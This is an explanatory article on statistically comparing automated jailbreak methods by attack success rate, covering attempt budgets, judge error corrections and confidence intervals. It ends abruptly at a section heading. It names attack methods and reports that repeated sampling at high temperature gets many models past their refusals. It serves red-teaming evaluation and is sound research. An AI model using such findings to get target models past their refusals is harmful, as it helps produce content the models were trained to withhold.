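# Statistical comparison of automated jailbreak methods: confidence intervals, racing and false discovery rate control

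## What is an attack success rate, and what does it mean for one method to beat another?

Developers train language models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help building a phishing website. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to comply anyway. People can write jailbreaks by hand, but researchers have also built programs, called automated jailbreak methods, that generate them for any request on a list. Researchers rank these methods by attack success rate (ASR), the share of requests on which a method succeeds. Safety teams use the ranking to decide which methods to run against their own models, and inventors of new methods use it to claim improvements over old ones.

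The ranking is based on a limited number of requests to a model whose answers are usually partly random, so luck accounts for some of the gap between any two methods. Medicine and other fields have long had statistical tools for estimating how much. To use them, a researcher first has to define what the percentage counts.

### The pieces of an experiment

The target model is the language model under attack, together with its settings. These settings are the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's text), the temperature (how much randomness enters the choice of each word) and the limit on response length. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) includes the settings in its definition because some methods change them without changing the wording of the request.

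A request is one harmful task from a test set. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight methods on the same 50 requests from a public collection, against each of three small models with freely downloadable weights. An attempt is one response drawn from the target model for one request. At any temperature above zero, a model can refuse on one attempt and comply on another, even with the same prompt.

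The judge, which can be a rule, a classifier or a person, labels each response a success or a failure. Formally, it is a function J that takes a response and its request and returns 1 or 0. Nguyen and colleagues used three judges: a search for stock refusal phrases, a trained classifier, and a second language model that scored each response against written criteria. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defences, used a classifier and had three people check a subset of its labels, settling disagreements by majority vote. Any judge makes mistakes, so Chouldechova and colleagues use separate symbols for the judge's label, which an experiment records, and the true success criterion, which researchers want to know about. They picture the true criterion as an expert's ruling on whether the response breaks the stated policy.

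### The outcome table

If we run every method on every request and have the judge label the results, we can record them in a table of zeros and ones. Here is a small invented example with two methods, T and C.

| Request | Method T | Method C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 |
| **ASR** | **4/6 = 67%** | **3/6 = 50%** |

The average of each column is that method's ASR. The rows matter too, because they show where the methods differ. Both methods succeed on requests 1 and 4 and fail on request 3, so those rows give some information about how hard the requests are but none about which method is stronger. Only requests 2, 5 and 6 distinguish T from C.

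*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses school exams to explain why it helps to test both methods on the same requests. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, the questions may account for the gap. If both take the same exam, the ten-point gap is stronger evidence that the second student is better. Statisticians call comparing two methods request by request a paired comparison, and it is possible only if someone saved the result for each request. Chouldechova and colleagues found the existing logs insufficient for their planned reanalysis and had to run new experiments.

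### One attempt or many

Every cell of the table hides a choice about counting. If each request gets a single scored attempt, the column average is a one-attempt ASR. Researchers often let a method try K times instead and enter a 1 if any of the tries succeeds, which gives an any-of-K ASR. With n requests, and with $J_{ik}$ for the judge's label on attempt k at request i,

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{K} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{k \le K} J_{ik}.$$

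The maximum is 1 if any label is 1. Both rates are shares of requests, but "attack success rate" suggests a share of attacks, and Chouldechova and colleagues call the phrase misleading for that reason. *Breaking the Assumptions* instead divides the number of jailbroken conversations by the total number of conversations, which does not give an any-of-K rate when a request gets several conversations.

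Extra attempts raise the any-of-K rate without any improvement in the method. Suppose each attempt at a given request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p. All K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

Nguyen and colleagues work this out for p = 0.01 and K = 90. The chance of at least one success in 90 tries is 1 − 0.99^90, or about 60%. A method that works once in a hundred tries now appears to work more often than not, even though the method itself hasn't changed.

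The formula describes one request with a fixed p, but a real test set mixes easy and hard requests. Two test sets can therefore have the same one-attempt ASR of 1% but very different any-of-90 ASRs. If every request has p = 0.01, the any-of-90 ASR is 60%. If a tenth of the requests have p = 0.1 and the rest have p = 0, it cannot exceed 10%. The average one-attempt rate is not enough to calculate the any-of-K rate. If attempts at each request are independent, putting the average into the formula gives an upper bound, and the true rate falls further below it the more p varies between requests.

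Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives attack success rates for two of Anthropic's models under prompt injection, a related attack in which the hostile instructions sit inside material the model reads. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rate was 0.5% on one attempt and 5.5% within 15, while the formula with p = 0.005 and K = 15 would give 7.2%. For Claude Opus 5, the rates were 0.2% and 2.0%, while the formula would give 3.0%. Both gaps are too large to be due to rounding, but test cases of unequal difficulty would produce them.

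The field has no standard names for these rates, so readers have to find each paper's definition. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that "Top-1" means an any-of-K rate in one large comparison of 17 methods, but elsewhere it means the score of the single prompt template that did best over the whole test set.

### What 65% against 40% establishes

Chouldechova and colleagues start by asking what a team could conclude if its new method T got an ASR of 65% on a target model and an existing method C got 40% on the same model.

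T succeeded more often on these requests, with these responses and this judge (65 versus 40). That claim is descriptive and needs no statistical inference.

But hardly anyone cares about those particular requests. The team wants to claim that T would also do better on requests it has not tried, and that is an inferential claim. It concerns a quantity that nobody has observed, namely the rate at which T would succeed across the whole population of requests that the test set represents. Statisticians call such a quantity an estimand, and they call the observed rate an estimate of it. For a one-attempt ASR the estimand is

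$$\alpha_T = P(\text{one attempt with method T succeeds on a request drawn at random from the population}),$$

and $\alpha_C$ is the same thing for C. The team has observed 65% and 40%. What it would like to assert is that $\alpha_T > \alpha_C$. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) sets up ordinary model benchmarks in the same way, treating the questions as random draws from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions.

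The requests are usually not a random sample, since somebody wrote or collected them. A claim about only those requests doesn't need the assumption of random sampling. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a publication of the US standards agency NIST, separate a model's performance on a fixed benchmark from its performance on all the items that could have been in it. Uncertainty about fixed-benchmark performance comes from the randomness of the responses. Uncertainty about the wider population also comes from which items happened to be included, so the intervals are wider. NIST's *New Report*, the web page announcing the publication, notes that two models can differ significantly on the fixed benchmark and not on the wider population. Similarly, the results for two jailbreak methods may support "T beats C on these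 50 requests" but not "T beats C on requests like these".

Calling T *better* is a further claim, which Chouldechova and colleagues class as evaluative. They compare it with a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the standard one. Even if the gap is real, a doctor will ask about side effects and cost before calling the new treatment superior. For a jailbreak method, the corresponding questions are how many attempts it needs, how much computation it uses, whether it requires access to the target model's internals, and whether the responses that the judge passed would help someone do harm. Methods given the same number of attempts may still use different amounts of computation because, as Nguyen and colleagues observe, some run auxiliary models in the background. If T had fifty attempts at each request and C had one, comparing their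 success rates is invalid regardless of statistical significance, like comparing two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another.

### Could it be luck?

How well success rates of 65% and 40% support the inferential claim depends on the number of requests, which the hypothetical doesn't specify. Suppose there were 20 requests, and T succeeded on 13 and C on 8. Suppose also that only one method succeeded on nine of these requests, T on seven and C on two.

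The null hypothesis is the assumption the team tests, here that T and C have the same true ASR. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as lopsided as the observed one, if the null hypothesis and all the other assumptions behind the calculation hold. Under this null hypothesis, each disagreement is like a fair coin toss, and nine tosses split seven to two or more unevenly, in either direction, 18% of the time. So p = 0.18, and the 25-point gap is weak evidence against the null hypothesis. With 100 requests and the same proportions (35 disagreements going to T and 10 to C), p drops below 0.001.

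The calculation behind p = 0.18 assumes the null hypothesis that the methods are equally good, so 0.18 is not the probability that they are. Reading it that way is the first of the 25 misinterpretations that Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) set out to correct in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. They also stress that the calculation depends on "all the other assumptions", one of which is that nobody chose this result for presentation because its p-value was small. A team that tried ten versions of T and reported the best has broken that assumption, so the reported p-value no longer has its defined meaning.

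A confidence interval is a range of true differences that are reasonably compatible with the data. For the team with 100 requests, a simple approximation puts the 95% interval for T's lead at about 13 to 37 points. For the team with 20, it runs from about −2 to 52, so the data are compatible with no lead at all or a very large one. The 95% describes the procedure. Over many valid studies, 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true difference, a long-run rate called coverage. Any one interval either contains the true difference or misses it. Trained people often get this wrong. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of how researchers, students and professionals read such results. In one of them, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a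 confidence interval, and only about 2% recognised all six as false.

The team can make two kinds of error. A Type I error, or false positive, is announcing a difference when the true rates are equal. Researchers limit how often this happens by choosing a threshold in advance, usually 0.05, and announcing a difference only when the p-value is at or below it. The team can also miss a difference that exists, which is a Type II error, or false negative. Power is the probability of detecting a true difference of a given size. If the true rates are 65% and 40%, and the methods disagree as often as they did above, the coin-toss test has a power of about 27% with 20 requests and well over 90% with 100. With 20 requests, the team would miss this 25-point gap nearly three times out of four, so failing to find a difference is very poor evidence that the methods are equal.

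### Three decisions

All of this assumes two methods chosen in advance. Nguyen and colleagues compare eight, and they say they do not claim that the differences are statistically significant. Someone might want to use a table like theirs in any of three ways, each of which needs different tools.

One goal is to estimate how far apart two methods are. On one of the three target models, with the language model as judge, the two highest scores were 50% and 46%, or 25 and 23 of the 50 requests. The useful result here is a confidence interval for the difference, computed from the paired rows.

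A safety team with a limited budget may only want to select the strongest of the eight methods, so it doesn't need to know whether the sixth really beats the seventh. It needs a small chance of choosing a poor method, and it would like to stop testing methods that are clearly behind. It should also treat the winning score as probably too high, because the top method has probably benefited from luck as well as strength.

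A benchmark may compare every pair of methods. Eight methods make 28 pairs, and testing each pair on three target models takes 84 tests. Even if no two methods differed, a threshold of 0.05 could produce about four false claims on average. Limiting the error rate of each test does not set the same limit on the error rate across the published list. That requires a correction that covers all the claims together, such as controlling the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false claims among the claims made.

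## When do two attack success rates measure the same thing?

Statistical tests account for chance differences between two attack success rates but assume the rates measure the same thing. If T's rate counts something different from C's, or if the judge is more lenient with T's responses, testing more requests only makes the team more confident in a wrong answer.

Chouldechova and colleagues propose two requirements for a meaningful comparison of ASRs. Conceptual coherence requires that the two estimands be comparable, and measurement validity requires that each observed rate measure its own estimand. To check either requirement, a researcher has to specify each estimand in full, with a success criterion, a population of requests, and the conditions under which the method works, such as its number of attempts and its access to the target model. Methods that work under different conditions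 have different estimands. The measurement is invalid if the test requests misrepresent the population or the judge's labels depart from the success criterion.

### Unequal numbers of attempts

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of mismatched estimands is a published comparison on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat. The paper that introduced the Generation Exploitation method reported an ASR of 89% for it, against 31% for GCG, an established method. For each request, Generation Exploitation drew eight responses under each of 49 generation settings, or 392 in all. A scoring model picked the most promising one, and the judge labelled it. GCG got a single response per request. The 89% is therefore close to an any-of-392 ASR, while the 31% is a one-attempt ASR.

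The extra attempts could account for the whole gap. Even a method with a 1% chance of success per attempt would reach 98% under the any-of-392 rule, according to the formula for repeated attempts. Generation Exploitation may still be the stronger method, but these two success rates aren't enough to show it. GCG produces 500 successive versions of its prompt for each request, so a fairer test would sample one response to each of 392 of those versions and count the request as a success if any response succeeds.

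Chouldechova and colleagues also tested whether the generation settings themselves mattered. They drew 49 responses to each of 100 requests under every setting. On the 13B model, the one-attempt ASR stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the any-of-49 ASR climbed as the temperature rose. The two rates diverged because a higher temperature lowered the success probability for many requests and raised it slightly above zero for others. These changes roughly cancelled in the average but not in the any-of-49 rate, because a request whose probability rises from zero to 3% has a 78% chance of at least one success in 49 attempts.

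A method that gets K attempts per request needs a baseline that also gets K attempts. The simplest baseline sends the unchanged request K times. Chouldechova and colleagues did this on Llama 2 7B Chat, using the 160 requests from the large comparison of 17 methods. Sampling 50 responses per request at a high temperature gave an ASR of 83%. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88% on that model, and most of the others were below 60%. The original comparison had allowed its methods about 50 attempts but sent each unchanged request only once, which gave a baseline of 31%.

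The 83% and the 88% come from different judges, so the remaining five-point difference means little. The target model is also old, and plain repetition is unlikely to work 83% of the time on a current, well-defended model. But a paper that reports an any-of-50 ASR on such a model still needs an any-of-50 baseline.

Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar check on Llama 2 7B at a more ordinary temperature of 0.8, the default in the software they used. They scored responses to 50 unchanged requests with a model judge. None of the requests succeeded with one response each, but half did with 100 responses each. One author read the responses informally and put the second figure nearer 42%. The size of the effect is uncertain, but it is clearly large on this model.

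Changing the number of responses each method gets can also reverse a ranking. Nguyen and colleagues compared two methods, rewriting and DeepInception, on Vicuna 7B, another model from 2023. When rewriting got up to 25 responses per request, spread over five separate searches, and DeepInception got one, rewriting led by 64% to 32%. When rewriting was cut to a single search with at most five responses and DeepInception got five, DeepInception led by 66% to 16%.

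The second experiment limited rewriting to a single search, which has fewer starting points as well as fewer attempts, so it is unclear how much of the swing came from each change. Nguyen and colleagues also did not repeat the complete runs, and they claim no statistical significance for any of these differences. Still, neither protocol is obviously correct, and a reader who saw only one would misjudge how stable the ranking is. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting success at several budgets, so that readers can compare methods at the budget they care about.

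### Requests that are not harmful

Even with equal budgets, an ASR can fail to measure how often attacks succeed if the requests are poor. In the comparison of 17 methods, 31% to 52% of single responses to unchanged requests counted as successes, depending on the target model. In some categories the figure was above 80%. Either the models were very unsafe or many of the requests were acceptable to answer.

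Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests in the "political activities" category with the OpenAI policy they were supposed to violate. They judged that answering one would clearly violate the policy, seven were borderline, and two were fine. Many were questions about whether the model could do something, such as write campaign emails, and didn't include the details needed to do it. Llama 3 refused the one clearly violating request. A high ASR in this category mostly means that a model often answers reasonable questions.

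Acceptable requests also distort a paired comparison of two methods. The target model will often answer them whichever method is used, which produces ties and shrinks the gap between the methods. If one method does lead on these requests, perhaps because the other garbles the question, a safety team can't infer from that lead how the methods compare on dangerous requests.

Comparisons between categories are even less reliable. Suppose a method scores 80% on requests about adult content and 40% on requests about violence. The model may be more vulnerable on the first topic, or the requests about it may be easier. Without some way of matching difficulty, we can't tell which from the two percentages.

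### Three judges and three rankings

Nguyen and colleagues found their largest discrepancies when they changed the judge. They tested each method with 50 requests on each of three target models, for 150 results per method. One method, which relies on translation into less common languages, succeeded in 144 of the 150 cases (96.0%) according to the search for refusal phrases, 94 (62.7%) according to the trained classifier, and 4 (2.7%) according to the model judge. It ranked first among the eight methods under the phrase search and the classifier, and last under the model judge.

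The responses explain much of this. In 31 of 50 final responses, Vicuna only translated the request back into English. These translations contain no refusal phrase, so the keyword search counts them as successes even though they don't help with the request.

The model judge is not simply the strictest of the three, since it gave DeepInception 56 successes out of 150 (37.3%) and the classifier gave it none. The disagreement also does not prove that the model judge is right. Nguyen and colleagues did not check the judge against independent human labels, and the same underlying model helps two of the eight methods write or select their prompts.

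Some of the disagreement between judges comes from different success criteria rather than error. "The model did not refuse" and "the model gave specific, convincing help" are different events, so success rates based on them have different estimands even if both judges work perfectly. Judge error is defined only relative to a fixed success criterion.

### How judge error changes a success rate

With the criterion fixed, a judge can miss a real success or label a failure as a success. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge labels as successes. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it labels as successes.

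Let a be the true one-attempt ASR. Out of all attempts, a share a really succeed, and the judge passes a fraction TPR of those. The remaining share 1 − a fail, and the judge passes a fraction FPR of those. Adding the two groups gives the ASR that the experiment will record on average:

$$E(\mathrm{ASR}) = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot a + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-a).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how one judge can produce different ASRs for two equally vulnerable target models. The same algebra applies to two equally strong methods. Suppose T and C both have a true rate of 50%. On C's responses the judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16, so C's recorded ASR averages 38% + 8% = 46%. On T's responses the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30, so T's averages 45% + 15% = 60%. T appears to lead by 14 points, and sending more requests will not remove the lead. The judge's overall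 accuracy is 80% on both sets of responses, so a paper that reported only accuracy would not reveal the problem.

If the judge has the same error rates for both methods, it shrinks a real lead but doesn't create a false one. Subtracting one method's formula from the other's shows that the recorded gap is the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR. With a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30, a true lead of 25 points becomes 15. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that a judge with these error rates overstates true success rates below 75% and understates those above it.

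*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared several judges with human majority votes on 596 responses. A classifier built for the task detected 97% of the real successes, while three general-purpose chat models detected between 6% and 65%. If half the attempts had succeeded and the chat models made no false positives, the least sensitive chat model would give an ASR of 3% and the most sensitive 33% on the same responses.

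Missed successes also matter when a rate has to exceed a threshold. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested leading commercial models in July 2026 and called a jailbreak "universal" if its ASR exceeded 75% in at least one subject area. If a judge caught three-quarters of real successes and had no false positives, even a jailbreak that worked every time would have an average measured ASR of 75% and would often miss that threshold. The researchers checked their judge against human labels and broke down its error rates by target model and subject area.

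*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that judges' errors depend on the attack method. It audited four judges on 6,642 human-labelled responses from five attack methods and four target models. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, many of the judges did little better than guessing, which would be right half the time. Their accuracy also depended on the combination of method and target. For unmodified requests, one judge was right on 45% of responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from Gemma 27B. Taking a majority vote among judges does not eliminate these errors, because on several requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

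The title somewhat overstates the result. Human labellers saw only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that nearly any judge gets right. The near-chance accuracy applies to this harder set, and we cannot tell from the data how many real successes the first judge missed. Poor accuracy on flagged responses still matters a great deal, because those are the responses counted as successes in an ASR.

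### False positives under any-of-K counting

A judge's small false-positive rate (FPR) can greatly inflate the ASR when a method gets many attempts at each request. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 1% of failed responses, independently of one another, and a method gets 50 attempts at each request but never succeeds. Substituting the FPR for p in the formula for repeated attempts gives an ASR of 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39.5%, as Nguyen and colleagues note. With one attempt per request, the same method and judge would produce an ASR of 1%. Unequal budgets therefore distort a comparison in two ways, because the method with more attempts has more chances both to succeed and to benefit from the judge's mistakes.

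The 39.5% figure is something of a worst case because it assumes that the judge's errors are independent. A judge may instead make most of its errors on a few requests, so that its false positives affect fewer requests overall. Measuring the size of the problem in a given study requires checking the whole procedure, with people reading the responses that decided each request's outcome.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* checks its automated judge against human judgments. One of its five methods draws up to 10,000 responses per request. In one of the paper's examples, this method had the highest attack success rate (ASR) according to the judge. It fell from first place to last when each ASR was multiplied by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people also considered harmful. This adjustment is rough because it ignores successes the judge missed. It also ignores that a request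 with several flagged responses is more likely to include a real success than precision alone implies. The paper therefore recommends collecting several flagged responses per request before declaring a success, instead of stopping at the first.

### Correcting for judge error

If a researcher knows the two error rates, the formula for the recorded ASR can be solved for the true rate:

$$a = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

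Epidemiologists know this as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states that using it requires TPR to exceed FPR, so that the judge does better than guessing. In the example with T and C, the corrected rates are (46 − 16)/60 = 50% and (60 − 30)/60 = 50%, which removes the false lead.

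The correction makes the confidence interval wider for two reasons. Dividing by TPR − FPR stretches every random fluctuation in the ASR along with the ASR itself. With a difference of 0.60, a margin of 3 points becomes 5. The error rates are also estimates, which come from a limited set of responses with human labels, and their uncertainty carries over into the result. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate. With n judged responses, $m_1$ human-labelled successes and $m_0$ human-labelled failures, it is

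$$\frac{\dfrac{\mathrm{ASR}(1-\mathrm{ASR})}{n}+a^2\,\dfrac{\mathrm{TPR}(1-\mathrm{TPR})}{m_1}+(1-a)^2\,\dfrac{\mathrm{FPR}(1-\mathrm{FPR})}{m_0}}{(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})^2}.$$

The first term in the numerator shrinks as the judge labels more responses, but the other two shrink only if people label more. C has one judged attempt at each of 1,000 requests, and both people and the judge have labelled 100 further responses, half of which are real successes. The uncorrected 95% interval is about 43% to 49%, which misses the true rate of 50%. The corrected interval is about 36% to 64%, and unlimited judge labels would narrow it only to about 37% to 63%.

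Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 needs about 200 human labels for an interval narrower than 10 points when the judge marks 30% of a very large test set as successful. This case is favourable because the judge would mark 30% as successful even if every attempt had failed, so the corrected estimate is zero and the interval extends only upward. For a true rate near 50%, the variance formula gives a width of about 18 points with the same 200 labels.

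It is often better to drop the judge and estimate the ASR from the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues' formulas imply that a judge equally accurate on successes and failures must be more than about 85% accurate before the correction can do better than the human labels alone, even with unlimited judge labels. None of the seven judges they tested reached the required accuracy on a benchmark where people choose the better of two chatbot answers, though one did on an easier benchmark of the same kind.

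Reusing one set of error rates for every method saves labelling, but it can make a comparison less accurate. Suppose the team pools human labels from T and C and gets an average TPR of 0.83 and FPR of 0.23. The corrected rates are then (46 − 23)/60 = 38% for C and (60 − 23)/60 = 62% for T. Although the methods are equally strong, the correction has increased T's false lead from 14 points to 23.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied this problem for models answering exam questions. On biology questions, the judges distinguished right answers from wrong ones far better for one model than for the other. With one judge, TPR − FPR was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. In one of the biology comparisons, correcting both models with the same error rates put the wrong model ahead, with an interval that excluded zero. Jailbreak methods change the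 style of responses much more than switching between two ordinary chat models does, so the same problem is likely when comparing them, even though exam answers differ from jailbreak responses. Fiedler recommends estimating TPR − FPR separately for each model and reporting the difference before using a shared correction.

The correction can also fail at low rates. If the judge passes 10% of responses and its estimated FPR is 16%, the corrected rate is −10%, which researchers usually report as zero. If the judge passes nothing, the formula has no information to work with. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines judges of automated customer-service transactions, concludes that a reported rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate without independent human labels. This matters for well-defended models, where a report of no successes might come from a strong defence or from a judge that misses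 most successes.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference is another way to combine a few human labels with many judge labels. It starts from the human labels and uses the judge labels only to adjust for chance differences between the responses people labeled and the rest.

Suppose people label 100 responses chosen at random and find that 53% are successes. The judge passes 48% of those same 100 responses, but only 46% of 1,000 others. That suggests the 100 responses were slightly richer in successes than usual, so the estimate should come down. In symbols, with $H$ for the human rate on the small sample, $J_s$ for the judge's rate on the same sample and $J_b$ for the judge's rate on the big one,

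$$\hat a = H + \lambda\,(J_b - J_s).$$

With λ = 1, as in the original version of the method, the estimate is 53 + (46 − 48) = 51%. A later version, PPI++, chooses λ from the data to make the interval as narrow as possible. When the judge is useless, the best λ is close to zero, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels.

If people label a random sample of the responses, the judge's errors don't bias this estimate, however large they are. The judge's rate is the same on average in the small sample and the big one, so the adjustment averages zero. Choosing λ from the data does add a small bias, which shrinks as the samples grow. The interval is narrower when the judge's labels follow the human labels more closely, because the adjustment then removes more of the small sample's random error.

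For C's responses, with a true rate of 50%, a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16, the approaches compare as follows.

| Estimate | Labels | Average result | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge only | 1,000 judge | 46% | ±3 points |
| Humans only | 100 human | 50% | ±10 points |
| Corrected for TPR and FPR | both | 50% | ±14 points |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | both | 50% | ±9 points |
| Prediction-powered, best λ (0.55) | both | 50% | ±8 points |

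The gain over human labels alone is modest here. With 100 human labels, the best λ gives the precision of about 150. A judge with a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.05 would reduce the margin of error to about 5 points, which would take about 380 human labels to match. The method therefore helps more when the judge is accurate, but a mediocre judge still can't replace human labelers.

Most recent work on model judges finds PPI++ more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Fiedler, 2026) found it more efficient for yes-or-no labels. In Fiedler's simulations, the coverage of PPI++ intervals stayed close to 95% as the judge got worse, while comparisons that shared one Rogan–Gladen correction lost coverage.

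Lee and colleagues defend the older Rogan–Gladen correction for a different reason, which is that it remains valid when the success rate changes, as long as TPR and FPR stay the same. Prediction-powered inference needs human labels from a sample that represents the responses under study. If people labelled a set in which 70% of attempts succeeded, and the team applies the results to a set in which 50% did, the prediction-powered estimate will generally be biased.

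The evidence casts doubt on the assumption that error rates are constant across jailbreak methods. A comparison of two methods is more reliable if the team collects human labels for a random sample of responses from each and uses prediction-powered inference. The team can apply the same formula to request-by-request differences between T and C, which keeps the benefit of pairing. However, every new method needs its own human labels.

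The team also has to choose the sample in advance. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most uses of the technique in AI evaluation assume that earlier results don't affect what is tested next. A study that stops testing weak methods early breaks that assumption and needs one of the newer versions designed for adaptive testing.

### Do standard benchmarks solve the problem?

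HarmBench and JailbreakBench, two public benchmarks for jailbreak research, arguably solve most of this problem already. Each tests every method on the same requests and judges responses the same way. HarmBench also fixes the length of responses, and JailbreakBench requires researchers to state what access each method has to the target model. If everyone followed one protocol that also fixed the number of attempts, nobody would compare a rate that counts any success in 392 attempts with a one-attempt rate.

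This addresses mismatched estimands well, but it does less for measurement validity. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that ASRs can mislead even when everything in the experiment is standard, because the same judge can make different errors on different methods' responses. Their example is response length, which HarmBench fixes because it found that ASR falls as responses get longer. But adding text to the end of a harmful response should rarely make it harmless, so the judge may just be less accurate on long responses. Fixing the length makes the ASRs consistent, but it doesn't correct the judge's errors.

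Differences in judge error between methods matter less when the lead is large. For one-attempt rates, the formula for the recorded ASR implies that if T is truly no better than C, and the judge does better than guessing, T's average recorded lead cannot exceed the larger of two differences: the judge's TPR on T's responses minus its TPR on C's, and the same difference in FPR. In the worked example, both differences are 14 points, and the false lead is also 14 points. Sampling luck aside, only the most erratic judges could therefore produce a false 40-point lead on a standard benchmark. A 5-point lead is not credible without human labels for both methods.

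### When a rate is unnecessary

Some testers do not need an ASR. If a developer wants to know whether a model can be made to give detailed help with a serious crime, one such response is enough to show that it can. The developer can study that response and fix the weakness without knowing how many requests would have worked or how many attempts the tester made. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore exclude this kind of testing from their criticism.

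A person has to read the response, because a single flag from an automated judge may be a false positive, especially after thousands of attempts. One confirmed failure is not enough to rank two methods. If T and C have each produced a confirmed failure, the team knows that both can work on this model, but it needs comparable rates to find out which works more often.

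## How uncertain is a single attack success rate?

If a method gets one scored attempt at each of 50 requests and succeeds on 32, its observed ASR is 64%. Even with a flawless judge, this is only an estimate, because a different 50 requests from the same population, or fresh responses to the same 50, would probably have given a somewhat different count.

### Four intervals for one rate

Four intervals are commonly used for a rate like this. All of them assume that the n outcomes are independent and that each is a success with the same probability α, the estimand. This assumption holds even when some requests are much harder than others, provided that the requests are random draws from a population and each gets one attempt, because the chance of success on a request not yet drawn is the population average, α. The assumption fails when outcomes come in related groups, such as several attempts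 at one request. The intervals also require the number of requests to be fixed in advance, so a team that stops when the rate looks good needs a different kind of interval.

Write s for the number of successes and p̂ = s/n for the observed rate. The simplest interval, the normal approximation, is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

The square root is the standard error, an estimate of how much p̂ would vary from one study to the next. The 1.96 comes from the bell curve, which has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre. The formula approximates the distribution of p̂ as a bell curve, which is accurate only when n is large and α is not too close to 0 or 1. It also approximates the standard error by using p̂ in place of the unknown α.

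The Wilson interval, from 1927, removes the second approximation. It contains every candidate value of α that lies within 1.96 standard errors of p̂, with the standard error calculated from the candidate itself. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96.$$

The centre of this interval is slightly closer to 50% than p̂ is, and the shift shrinks as n grows.

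The Clopper–Pearson interval, from 1934, does without the bell curve and uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower limit L is the rate at which s or more successes would have a probability of 2.5%. Its upper limit U is the rate at which s or fewer would:

$$\sum_{k=s}^{n}\binom{n}{k}L^k(1-L)^{n-k}=0.025,\qquad \sum_{k=0}^{s}\binom{n}{k}U^k(1-U)^{n-k}=0.025.$$

If there are no successes, L is 0, and if there are no failures, U is 1.

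The fourth interval is Bayesian and needs one more assumption, a prior distribution that describes which rates were plausible before the experiment. If every rate from 0 to 1 was equally plausible, then after s successes in n trials the updated distribution, called the posterior, is

$$\alpha \mid s \sim \mathrm{Beta}(s+1,\; n-s+1).$$

The interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of that distribution. Given the prior, α has a 95% probability of lying inside it. People often misread an ordinary confidence interval this way.

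| 95% interval | 32 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 50.7% to 77.3% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 50.1% to 75.9% | 0% to 7.1% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 49.2% to 77.1% | 0% to 7.1% |
| Beta posterior | 50.1% to 75.9% | 0.05% to 7.0% |

For 32 successes in 50 requests, the choice of interval hardly matters, because all four are about 26 to 28 points wide. A team with this result can conclude little more than that the method works on somewhere between half and three-quarters of the population. Splitting a test set into categories makes the intervals much wider. If a method succeeds on 8 of the 10 requests in one category, the Wilson interval runs from 49% to 94%.

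With no successes in 50 trials, the normal interval has zero width, as if the data proved that the method never works. The bootstrap, which resamples the data many times and records how the rate varies, also gives an interval of zero width, because every resample contains only zeros. Under the other intervals, a true rate of 7% is still compatible with the data.

A team that saw no successes in n requests and only wants an upper limit on the success rate can use a one-sided 95% confidence limit. The exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. For 50 requests it is 5.8%. Bringing it below 1% takes 299 requests with no successes.

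### How often the intervals miss

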